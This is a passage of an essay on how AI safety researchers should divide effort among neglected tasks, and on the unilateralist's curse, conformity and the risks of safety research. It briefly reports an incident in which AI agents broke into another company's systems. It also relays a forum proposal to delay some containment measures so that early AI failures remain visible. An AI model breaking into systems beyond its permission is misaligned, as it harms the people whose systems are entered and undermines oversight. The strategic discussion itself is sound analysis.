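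The top priority may have a minimum size too. If it needs 50 people to produce anything, her departure would lose all 393 units. The interpretability researcher thought this plausible for alignment, since half-finished methods might not reduce the risk at all. In that case the field should put everyone on the most promising route. Another forum participant doubted that anyone could write down the real relationship between people and results, and gave the example of a brilliant researcher who could never solve the problem alone but might with an organisation's support.

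Before using the table of thresholds, a researcher should ask what she could finish alone. One person can write a survey of past incidents, but an auditing firm needs staff and clients before it has any effect.

### Concentrating, spreading and choosing by fit

In the example above, the first well-suited person on the unassigned task adds more than the fiftieth at the top priority, even though the top priority is ten times as important. Some people in the field think researchers should instead concentrate on whatever matters most. One forum participant argued that if one cause is far more important than another, dividing effort between them makes no sense, just as donors who believe one charity is best give it all their money. This reasoning works for a small donor, whose gift hardly changes what the next dollar achieves, but it works less well for a field choosing where to send its people.

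Others want the field to pursue a wider range of approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) considers a line of research worthwhile if it rests on reasonable assumptions that other groups are not exploring. Its example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but started from premises nobody else shared. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that the field should pursue agendas that would fail for different reasons ("decorrelated failure modes"). He also thought that if powerful AI was coming soon, the existing teams might not have time to try ideas one at a time.

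The usual objection is that this borrows a rule from investors, who accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk. AI safety researchers only want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they have no reason to pay for a smoother ride. The objection is correct about investors, but spreading can also raise the chance of success itself. Suppose 100 researchers on approach A have a 30% chance of solving the problem. Fifty on A would have a 25% chance, and 50 on a weaker approach B a 15% chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, splitting the group gives

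1 − 0.75 × 0.85 = 36%

which is better than 30%. But if B can work only where A also works, the split gives just 25%, and everyone should stay on A. So the case for spreading depends on the approaches really failing for different reasons. An unassigned task that relies on the same assumptions as the top priority gets no support from it.

Kidd thought that starting a new line of work took a "research lead", someone with their own account of the danger and of how their research would reduce it, and that the field lacked such people. His evidence was a few anecdotes. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after a long hiring freeze, took on five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Kidd helps run MATS, which trains research leads, so he had an interest in this conclusion, though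 MATS also found supervisors scarce when it conducted interviews in late 2025. If he is right, spreading researchers across more lines of work requires the people whom established projects most need to keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, puts much less weight on this kind of calculation. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he recommends collecting several options that could each plausibly be the best, then choosing the one that suits you and that you feel energetic about. Even when it is hard to tell which of two jobs matters more, he says, you may know quite well which one you would be good at.

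Karnofsky's rule of choosing by personal fit is sensible when options are close in value. If a researcher values two tasks at 10 and 15, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the difference means little, so she should choose the first if she would be twice as productive at it. But personal fit can't make up for a task probably being 50 times less valuable, and Karnofsky applies his rule only after ruling such tasks out. The rule therefore doesn't cover how a neglected task gets onto the shortlist.

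Karnofsky lists 39 projects that might be tasks of this kind, though he warned that they were just things he had come across. One is to work out when researchers may lie to an AI system in experiments and how they could make it a promise it had reason to believe, an area he thought was getting little attention. Another is to track how many people say they are in love with an AI or have a close friendship with one, which he knew of few people working on. He also thinks most people who want to work on AI safety should now apply to an existing organisation, because funders' demand for founders was much stronger five years earlier. He acknowledges that his wife cofounded Anthropic and that their family has a large financial stake in it, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for jobs at AI companies somewhat, but his advice about fit applies wherever someone works.

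He came closest to a numerical rule on whether safety researchers should gather at the most responsible AI company or go where nobody else cares about safety. He suggested that eight or nine in ten should choose the responsible company and the rest should go elsewhere. People who had joined the companies that needed them more seemed to him more disappointed with the result. Each researcher could ask where she falls in that distribution, or choose at random.

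Choosing at random helps keep everyone from making the same choice. If all 50 people at the top priority did the calculation above with the same numbers, they would all stay or all leave. If each instead leaves with a 2% chance, one person goes on average, but there is still a 36% chance that nobody goes and a 26% chance that two or more do. Random choice is therefore a reasonable way to divide hundreds of people between broad areas, but for a single task, the 50 would do better to talk to each other.

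All of these positions depend on estimates of value, and people get little feedback to base them on. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman cowrote, describes "hidden failure", in which a project wins users, citations and grants but does nothing to reduce the danger. A researcher working on a popular top priority gets that kind of approval all the time and may overestimate what she adds. If she leaves for a task nobody else has noticed, she won't get even that approval. But one reader pointed out that far more people compete to make money than to reduce catastrophic risk, so an ordinary person is more likely to find a good opportunity that others have missed in reducing risk than in making money.

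### Work that companies would pay for anyway

In 2026 a forum writer argued that safety work similar to what AI companies already do may have almost no effect. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems safe, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. In the writer's model, a company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn it no more than a dollar spent on making its systems more capable. If an outside group supplies some of that safety for free, the company spends less on it and puts the savings into capabilities, so the total amount of safety work hardly changes.

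The argument lowers one input to the threshold calculation, the chance that nobody else does the task. Suppose a task has V = 50, five times the value used above, and there is a 90% chance that companies would do it. At half fit and after the switching cost, the researcher would add 1.24 by taking it, less than the 1.98 she adds by staying.

The writer does not measure how much companies cut back. Karnofsky reports that when a company's safety staff leave, it replaces them with people from capabilities work. That supports the argument, although the people who move also stop building capabilities. Much depends on the kind of help outsiders give. They probably do replace a company's spending if they deliver a finished filter that it would otherwise have built. But if they discover a method that makes each dollar of safety work go twice as far, the company may well keep spending the same amount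 and end up with a safer system. The writer also accepts that people who care about catastrophic risk may do the same job better than a company's default hire, because they are less likely to hide a problem without fixing it.

*When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes highly theoretical safety research, which plausibly would not happen otherwise, from empirical work, which someone else is more likely to do. Research agents make that even more likely for empirical work, since a company can now test many ideas against a reliable score for very little money.

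The forum writer's second argument is more speculative. Visible accidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety, but the alarm fades as accidents become rarer. The writer thought companies' commercial reasons to invest in safety had grown considerably after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. On this view, a researcher who prevents small accidents also prevents the reaction to them. The writer suggests that companies should not yet adopt some measures for containing misbehaving AI, so that early failures remain visible while AI is too weak to take over. This would be safe only if someone could tell when that period was about to end. The writer doesn't know when it will end and says it could be soon.

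The writer recommends supporting political advocacy, ways to check that countries are complying with a treaty, and ambitious alignment research that companies have little commercial reason to fund. AI companies could respond to more advocacy by lobbying harder, but that would at least cost them money. The first argument alone is enough for a researcher to accept this advice.

### Work that adds people to the field

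In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal comes closer than anyone else discussed here to telling people to leave their present priorities. She is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds programmes to bring people into the field. She believes that many new hires at large safety organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding such programmes or joining them early.

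Bergal's basic argument is that a researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has roughly doubled her own lifetime contribution for little time. Bergal's main evidence that this is feasible is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked in the area or seemed likely to. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation funded by her team among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

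The survey has weaknesses, most of which Bergal points out. Her team ran it and found some respondents through the programmes it was assessing. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. It can't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, who supports her conclusion, says that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster but that he would probably have got there eventually.

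That uncertainty can change whether recruiting is worth more than research. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in two people who each work for five years, and there is an 80% chance that each would have come anyway. The recruiter has added an expected two researcher-years. If each is worth 1.98, the total is 3.96, twice what she would have added by doing research that year. If the recruits have only two useful years before AI overtakes them, she has added an expected 0.8 of a researcher-year, worth 1.58, and should have stayed in research.

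A commenter who expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028 made this objection, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal replied that the objection applied mainly to work with school pupils, and that she had seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Her reply addresses the worry that training is slow, but not the possibility that the useful period will be short.

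A larger problem is that the field already has more beginners than it can supervise. Bergal's list of useful projects includes programmes for mid-career professionals, who are more likely to have the experience the field lacks. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that anyone able to start a strong programme should seriously consider it, but he didn't know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could do so. Bergal has no rigorous way to compare this work with research. In 2021 she judged her team's work to be several times as valuable as her other job, funding technical research, but she thinks the gap has narrowed since then.

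### Trials, handovers and requests to funders

A researcher can try the task for a few weeks before deciding whether to move to it for a year. In the worked example, she expected the task's V to be 10 and should narrowly have stayed at her top priority. Suppose she thinks V is equally likely to be 2 or 18, and that she could find out which in a four-week trial. She would give up 0.15 units of work at her top priority during the trial. If V is 18, she switches and gains 1.89, and if it is 2, she goes back. Her expected gain is half of 1.89, minus the 0.15 she gave up, which is 0.79.

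Real trials are less informative than this. In four weeks she may learn whether she can do the work and whether anyone wants the result, but probably not whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely. A trial by one person is also a poor test of a task that needs three. She should decide beforehand what would make her stop, because it is easy to keep extending a project that is going moderately well.

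If she isn't the right person, she can pass the idea on, as Brundage did with his five topics. Spending a week writing it up would mean giving up about 0.04 units. A well-suited person who left the same top priority for the task would add about 5 more units than by staying, ignoring what that person would lose by switching. So her week is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding such a person by one percentage point. A title on a list may not be enough to do that, so she could describe the first month's work, the likely cost and why others turned the task down, and offer to advise whoever takes it on.

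A funder may be able to find someone the researcher doesn't know, and can also make it easier for that person to switch. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that funders insure the people they encourage to start new programmes. Anyone whose project failed and who couldn't find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected such people to find work within months, so the promise would cost little. A researcher who asks a funder for this kind of help can keep working on her top priority while she waits for an answer.

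## The unilateralist's curse and how a careful person should respond to it

A researcher deciding whether to take on a neglected task has to consider the harm it might do, which is easy to underestimate. If many people could do the task, whoever does it is probably the person least worried about that harm.

In 1859 a wealthy Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. He reportedly thought that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, someone will take harmful steps too often, even if every member means well.

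The winner's curse in auctions is a similar problem. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

### How the curse arises

Suppose that any of N people could carry out a plan, with the same result whoever does it. The plan's true value, V*, is positive if the plan would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate equals V* plus an independent random error, and each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

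Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the plan is harmful, a person acts only when her error is large enough to make a negative value look positive. She therefore holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. So

chance that at least one person acts = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that V* = −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Then F(1) is about 0.841, and the formula gives:

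| People who could act | Chance that the harmful plan goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% with four people, but the exact figure is 49.9%. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), has the same model and figures.

In this model, the highest estimate alone decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. This is a problem even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action. The average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but it doesn't affect the outcome.

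Very bad plans are less likely to go ahead than the table might suggest, because few people make a mistake that large. With five people and V* = −2, the chance that someone acts falls to 11%. With V* = −0.1 it is 95%, but little harm follows. The expected damage is greatest for plans near −1. When a plan is good, extra people help, because only one of them has to notice. Five people would all miss a plan worth +1 about 0.01% of the time, compared with 16% for one person.

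### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can carry out or block a plan whatever the others think. Under their *principle of conformity*, people in such a situation who are trying to serve the common good should act alone less often, by just enough that the group can expect to carry out neither too many plans nor too few. They may therefore still act alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to follow the principle.

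One response is for people to share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve their disagreement. This works well when it is possible, but a researcher may not know who else could carry out the plan. Discussing the plan can also cause the harm itself, for instance if the plan is to publish a method for making a virus spread through the air. And well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion.

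A researcher who can't consult anyone can correct her own estimate of a plan's value. Sensible bidders in an auction ask what the item is probably worth if theirs turns out to be the highest bid, so they offer less than their initial estimate. Similarly, the researcher can ask how good the plan would be if she were the most optimistic person in the group and everyone else had decided against it.

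Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values of plans also follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should do so if her estimate of the plan's value is above zero. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If one of the four estimates the value at 1 and the other three estimate it lower, their lower estimates exactly offset hers, and the plan's expected value is zero.

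Under the same assumptions, the table shows how much the correction helps a group of four. The last column is the average over all possible plans, good and bad. Someone who always knew the true value would score 0.40.

| How the group decides | Plan worth −1 goes ahead | Plan worth +1 goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.23 |
| One member decides for everyone | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
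| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% | 0.33 |
| They average their estimates and act if the result is above 0 | 2% | 98% | 0.36 |

If all four act on their own judgement, the group does worse than if only one of them had looked at the plan. If they all use the bar, the group does better than that one person would, without any communication, though it also misses a few more good plans. But each person has to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable their estimates are and that they are using the same bar. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. A researcher can still apply the general lesson and demand a stronger case when more people could have acted.

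The remaining way to avoid the curse is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, because the group would make no more mistakes than one person would. But nobody would accept such a rule, and the tallest person may have poor judgement.

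Existing laws and customs are more promising. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. Where no such custom exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

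A majority vote also works well in the model, because one person's wild overestimate can't decide it. If a vote isn't possible, a researcher can imagine one and act only if she thinks most of the people able to carry out the plan would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an imagined vote will remove only part of the curse.

It isn't obvious who should vote. Restricting the vote to people capable of carrying out the plan biases the result towards action, because it excludes anyone who foresaw harm and so never acquired the ability. It also excludes millions of people whom the plan may affect. But if the plan is to reveal a dangerous discovery, outsiders can't judge it properly without learning what the discovery is. Bostrom and colleagues raise these problems without settling them. They also think fairness may count in favour of excluding someone who wants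 to vote but intends to ignore the result.

### Whether rational people still fall under the curse

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but points out that it assumes group members ignore what their own position implies. The post therefore disputes the common view that the curse affects any well-meaning group whose members act alone. It borrows its argument from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studied juries that must be unanimous to convict.

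Suppose three or more people are considering a plan that is equally likely to be good or bad. They can't communicate, and each has a private impression of the plan, with the same probability of being right. The post shows that they can't all be acting rationally if each follows her own impression.

Suppose a person thinks the plan is good. If anyone else is going to act, her choice changes nothing, so she only needs to consider the case in which nobody else acts, called the *decisive case*. If everyone follows their own impression, the others all hold back only when they all think the plan is bad. She is no better a judge than they are, and they outnumber her, so in the decisive case the plan is probably bad and she should hold back too.

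With 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, she would have one favourable impression against 14 unfavourable ones. Hers cancels one of theirs, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds that the plan is bad, so the odds against it are 3^13 to one, or about 1.6 million to one.

If everyone reasons this way, though, they all hold back regardless of what they think, and she can no longer infer the others' opinions from their inaction. She should then trust her own impression and act, but so should everyone else, which brings back the original problem.

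The way out is for each person who likes the plan to act only some of the time, at random. Call the probability x. The group is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing her behaviour alone, when the inaction of the 14 others exactly cancels her own favourable impression. Suppose that acting on a bad plan and missing a good one are equally costly. Then

[(1 − 0.25x) / (1 − 0.75x)]^14 = 3

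The fraction compares one other person's chance of holding back when the plan is bad with their chance of holding back when it is good. The 3 reflects her own impression, which is three times as likely to be favourable if the plan is good as if it is bad. Solving for x gives about 0.15, so a person who thinks the plan is good acts about 15% of the time.

| How the 15 people decide | Harmful plan goes ahead | Good plan is missed |
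|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Everyone who likes the plan acts 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One person decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | under 2% | under 2% |

So the curse affects rational people less, but they still go wrong 30% of the time, counting both kinds of mistake equally. That is worse than letting one of them decide. In the earlier example, only people with strong evidence acted. Here every favourable impression is equally strong, so luck determines who acts.

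The curse also levels off as the group grows, with the chance that a harmful plan goes ahead settling at about 42% and the chance that a good one is missed at about 19%. If acting wrongly is one and a half times as bad as wrongly holding back, these chances become 29% and 35%. People who are more afraid of doing harm do less of it but miss more good plans, while a vote reduces both kinds of mistake.

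A commenter objected that the post seemed to present a proof of Bostrom and colleagues' point as a rebuttal, since thinking about the decisive case is one of the ways they recommend for following their principle. The post's author replied that it wasn't meant as a rebuttal. The 2013 working paper had described a similar case, in which people who receive a signal that is right 75% of the time should act on it only sometimes, and less often as the group grows. The main disagreement is about whether real people reason like this.

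Some evidence suggests that they do. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and had them vote as if on a jury. When a conviction had to be unanimous, many voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. That is rational in this game, because a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict, in which case they probably had information pointing to guilt. But the individual votes matched the theory better than the groups' verdicts did.

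*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the curse more directly, in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. *Unilateralist* (Baldava) describes one of the games. A reward is in one of two boxes, and each member of a group has a private clue of known reliability. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. In a large group, a member should therefore insist on B only if her clue is very strong.

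Across the experiments, people usually acted alone too often. They imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But fear of being solely to blame sometimes made them turn down a choice that looked good. This fear mattered most when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. These results support Bostrom and colleagues' doubts about relying on people to correct their own estimates.

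Both arguments also assume that everyone has considered the plan. Suppose instead that each of the 14 others may never have examined it, but would have acted if they had examined it and liked it. If the chance that each of them examined it is 50%, a researcher who likes the plan should put the chance that it is good at under 3%. If the chance that each examined it is only 5%, she should put the chance that it is good at 68% and go ahead. The dividing line is again about 15%, because someone who rarely examines plans is as likely to hold back as someone who always examines them but rarely acts.

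### People who were right to act alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that history is full of people who did great good by defying those around them. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. A principle that discouraged such people would prevent a lot of good.

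Bostrom and colleagues concede that if we test the principle against history, it isn't at all clear that universal adoption would have made things better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. In 2013 they also considered Galileo, and called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to imply that he should have obeyed the Church.

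"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives several replies to the objection that lone actors have sometimes done good. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget a larger number who did damage. Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the American public. Other forces, such as deference to authority, may also have held people back so strongly that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

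The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. It would be surprising for a reckless gambler to win hundreds of separate bets, but less surprising for one to win a single bet. Lone scientists and inventors may all have been making what was in effect the same bet, that new knowledge would turn out well. This is logically possible, but the same argument could excuse almost any principle with a poor record, so I give it little weight.

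A better reply is that many of the famous cases don't fit the model, which concerns people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Schindler and the Nazis had no common aim, and neither did Tubman and the slaveholders. A commenter on the post made the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis is a harder case, because the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing on one ward, count the deaths, and stop if it failed, whereas someone who releases rabbits can't undo it.

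Joseph Rotblat's story shows how hard it can be to judge whether even one person's decision was right. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who had the same idea may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this triggered the British atomic project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom et al. think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

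Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether the past is a good guide. Some thought that one person's invention can now do irreversible damage to the whole world, so a habit that used to have good results could suddenly become disastrous. Others replied that people in every age could have said the same about their inventions.

### Existing pressure to conform

People already have many reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the risk of losing funding or promotion. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity would only add to these. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already unconsciously conform about the right amount. If so, anyone who also followed the principle deliberately would be too cautious.

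The group of four shows how large this mistake could be. Suppose social pressure already makes each member hold back unless her estimate is above 1, the correct bar. If they all read about the curse and raise the bar to 2, they will almost never carry out a plan worth −1, but they will miss a plan worth +1 half the time. Their average value falls from 0.33 to 0.23, which is about what they would get with no correction at all.

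Bostrom and colleagues accept this objection in theory. If a group is already biased against acting alone, following their principle would make the bias worse. They expect the pressure against acting alone to vary by setting, and suggest that it may be weak in modern science, which rewards originality. I think a researcher should ask what would happen to her if she acted and was wrong. Fear has probably made her cautious enough if she would lose her job, but probably not if she would mostly gain attention.

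Pressure to conform can also damage the opinions a group needs to make good decisions. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) accepts that copying others is often sensible, since they may know something you don't. But its model of a scientific community shows that conformity can affect scientists' beliefs in complex ways, and conformity did harm in some of its case studies. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* offered the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. A researcher who thinks her colleagues are wrong should therefore tell them so, unless the information itself is dangerous. This can be hard, because a group that punishes people for acting alone may soon start to punish them for disagreeing.

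### People who block a plan

The curse also applies when individuals can block a plan. If any one of five people can veto it, a good plan worth +1 fails 58% of the time, because only one person has to underestimate it enough to veto it. The calculation is the same as before with the signs reversed. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions, though many of those vetoes reflect national interests more than honest mistakes about the common good.

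The principle of conformity also applies to vetoes. Someone with a veto should ask how good the plan would look if she were the most pessimistic person in the group and everyone else wanted to go ahead. The curse therefore doesn't justify every refusal. A member of a committee that funds only what everyone approves should be slower to say no than she would be if the decision were hers alone. When one person can go ahead and another can stop her, it is unclear which of them is acting unilaterally. They would do better to ask what the rest of the group thinks than to argue about it.

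### Shared aims and independent errors

The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about facts. When people want different things, a majority may oppose a plan only because its members would lose by it. Helping such a group coordinate can even be harmful. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if they don't defer to each other. Before treating other people's refusal as evidence against a plan, a researcher should ask whether they would have agreed to one that was good for the world but bad for them.

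The errors may not be independent either. Suppose that half the variance in each person's error comes from a mistake shared by the whole group, perhaps because they all trust the same expert. With five people, the chance that someone carries out a plan worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%, because the group behaves more like a smaller one. This weakens the curse, but it also makes voting and averaging less effective, since neither can remove a shared mistake.

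A commenter gave the example of a population in which 90% get their opinion from one guru, so the majority view is really only one view. If the other 10% follow many different teachers and still agree that the guru is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence. The important number is how many objectors judged the plan for themselves, as it is with people who pass over an undone task.

### When institutions already correct for it

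In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) thinks that the argument is correct but that society often deals with the problem without anyone knowing the theory. He imagines a scientist who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. Many competing scientists screen molecules in the same way, so the most optimistic of them may be wrong. He thinks she should almost certainly pass it on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own ideas, but a market economy benefits from having many of them try.

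The numbers support him where the later checks are good. If four people could each start a plan worth −1, there is a 50% chance that one of them will. If a later stage stops nine in ten harmful plans, the chance that the plan gets through falls to 5%. Raising everyone's threshold for starting a plan to 1 would reduce the harm further, but it would also block some good plans before anyone had tested them.

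Armstrong thinks people most need to consider the curse where such checks are missing or unsuited to the danger. One case is a small chance of an extreme disaster, since such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn from. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended by citing the reviews they use for ordinary projects. He also includes badly regulated industries, such as the makers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies that have no rules yet. He names future AI as an example of all three.

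His argument gives a researcher an easier check than estimating V*. She can ask who could stop the plan once she has started, whether they would notice the harm in time, and whether they could still undo it. If she can name such people, she can usually act on her own judgement and let them correct her. If there are none, then before starting she should either consult the others who could have acted or wait for a much stronger case.

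## Which undone safety work carries unilateralist risk

Most undone safety work can't hurt anyone much except the person who wastes a year on it. The exceptions are steps that fit the assumptions behind the curse, and a researcher can look for them by asking four questions:

- Can one person or organisation take the step without anyone else's agreement?
- Do its effects fall on everyone, and not mainly on whoever takes it?
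- Could it do harm that is hard to undo?
- Have other people considered it and held back?

This list is reconstructed from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model. A step carries serious unilateralist risk only if all four answers are yes. If the step needs a partner, the most optimistic researcher can't take it alone. If she bears the consequences of her own mistakes, she has good reason to avoid them, and if someone can quickly reverse the step, a mistake can't do much harm. If nobody else has considered the step, she may still be wrong, but not because she is the most optimistic member of a group.

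*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* discusses campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern. The essay similarly argues that freedom to act alone can do good on balance when the downsides are minor and easy to reverse, or when they fall on the person acting while everyone shares the benefits.

### Who counts as part of the group

In the formula for the curse, N is the number of people who have considered the step and could take it, which is usually far smaller than the number of people in the field. Suppose 40 people could release a tool whose true value is −1, and they misjudge it as often as the people in the earlier examples. If all 40 have considered releasing it, the chance that somebody will is 99.9%. If each has only a 5% chance of having considered it, about two people will have, and the chance of a release falls to 27%.

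A shortage of capacity often keeps the number of people considering a step small, because those able to take it are too busy to think about it. This removes most of the unilateralist's curse but not the ordinary risk of being wrong. The number can also grow. The digital minds essay predicts that the danger will increase as more advocates join, and cheap research agents may increase it for software, since more people can now build any given tool.

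These are rough answers for five kinds of undone work:

| Step | One person can do it | Effects fall on everyone | Hard to undo | Others held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published experiment | Yes | Rarely | No | Often, for lack of time or credit |
| Releasing a safety tool that speeds up AI capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, in private |
| Making a public statement | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often, sometimes out of fear |
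| Approaching lawmakers | A meeting, but not a law | If a law results | Depends on the later checks | Few have had time to consider it |
| Campaigning for digital minds | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Probably |

If a repeated experiment turns out to be pointless, the researcher has lost a few months and everyone else is where they were. Her time matters to the field too, and the most optimistic of several researchers is the most likely to waste it. But the model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, and the field loses much more when a mentor wastes three months than when a junior with no other project does. The loss also stops when she stops. She already counts the other work she could have done when she compares the task with her top priority, so if she also raises her bar because of the curse, she counts the same loss twice.

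An experiment is an exception if its original team withheld some details because those details could help someone do harm. Publishing a complete version could meet all four tests.

### When safety research does harm

A tool that makes models safer may also make them more capable. A single team can release it, nobody can then recall the copies, and other teams may have built something similar and kept quiet about it.

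A forum writer examining how safety research can do harm distinguishes two meanings of "capability": what an AI system can do, and how well people can get what they want from it. Safety research improves the second almost by definition. It may also improve the first, because a system that learns human values from examples may need a very good model of human psychology.

The writer worries mainly that safety research will lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. A company suffers only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than everyone else would want. Suppose it releases any system that it thinks has less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the research, the risk is 10% and the company waits. The research cuts the risk to 4%, so the company releases the system. The system is safer, but the world now faces a 4% risk that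 it didn't face before.

If the company was less careful than it seemed and would have released the system anyway, the same research cut the risk from 10% to 4%. With these made-up numbers, the research reduces risk overall if the chance of a release without it was above 40%. If companies rarely hold systems back, most safety research meets that condition. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the system and anything useful the company might have done while it waited. It resembles Wei Dai's argument about legible problems, and commenters' doubts about that argument apply here too.

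The writer thinks the value of safety research depends largely on whether safety comes in degrees. If a slightly safer system does slightly less damage, all safety research helps. If safety is all or nothing and very hard to achieve, a modest amount of research barely changes the chance of a final disaster, but it fixes the small failures that would have kept weaker systems off the market. The writer's example is a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which nobody would buy. The worst case is that the problem is very hard and company leaders don't realise it. The research looks best if the outcome could go either way and fairly ordinary methods are enough.

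Companies are unlikely to do theoretical research themselves, so it could do more good than experiments, but also more harm. A theorist could supply the missing step that makes a nearly general AI profitable but not safe, when the company building it might otherwise not have found that step for years.

The writer was unsure of the overall balance but favoured continuing the research, arguing that it is easier to stop a programme than to start one. A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because a line of work can be very hard to end once people earn their living from it, especially if only those people can judge whether it is any good. The reader's point seems right for an organisation with staff and grants, but a researcher on a six-week project can still stop fairly easily.

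The unilateralist's curse is a danger for releases that would noticeably change what companies can build. Most safety papers change very little by themselves, so the curse doesn't ordinarily apply to them.

### The Statement on AI Risk

More than one person was behind the best-known public statement about AI risk, but nobody put it to a vote. Machine-learning researcher David Krueger initiated it, by his own account, and the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023. Its one sentence calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

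The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the Statement is from the Center, and that the Center hosts it and verified signatories by email or personal contact. This is compatible with Krueger's claim, since one person can start a project that another organisation carries out. The Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, says the Statement was meant to make extinction risk a more acceptable subject of debate.

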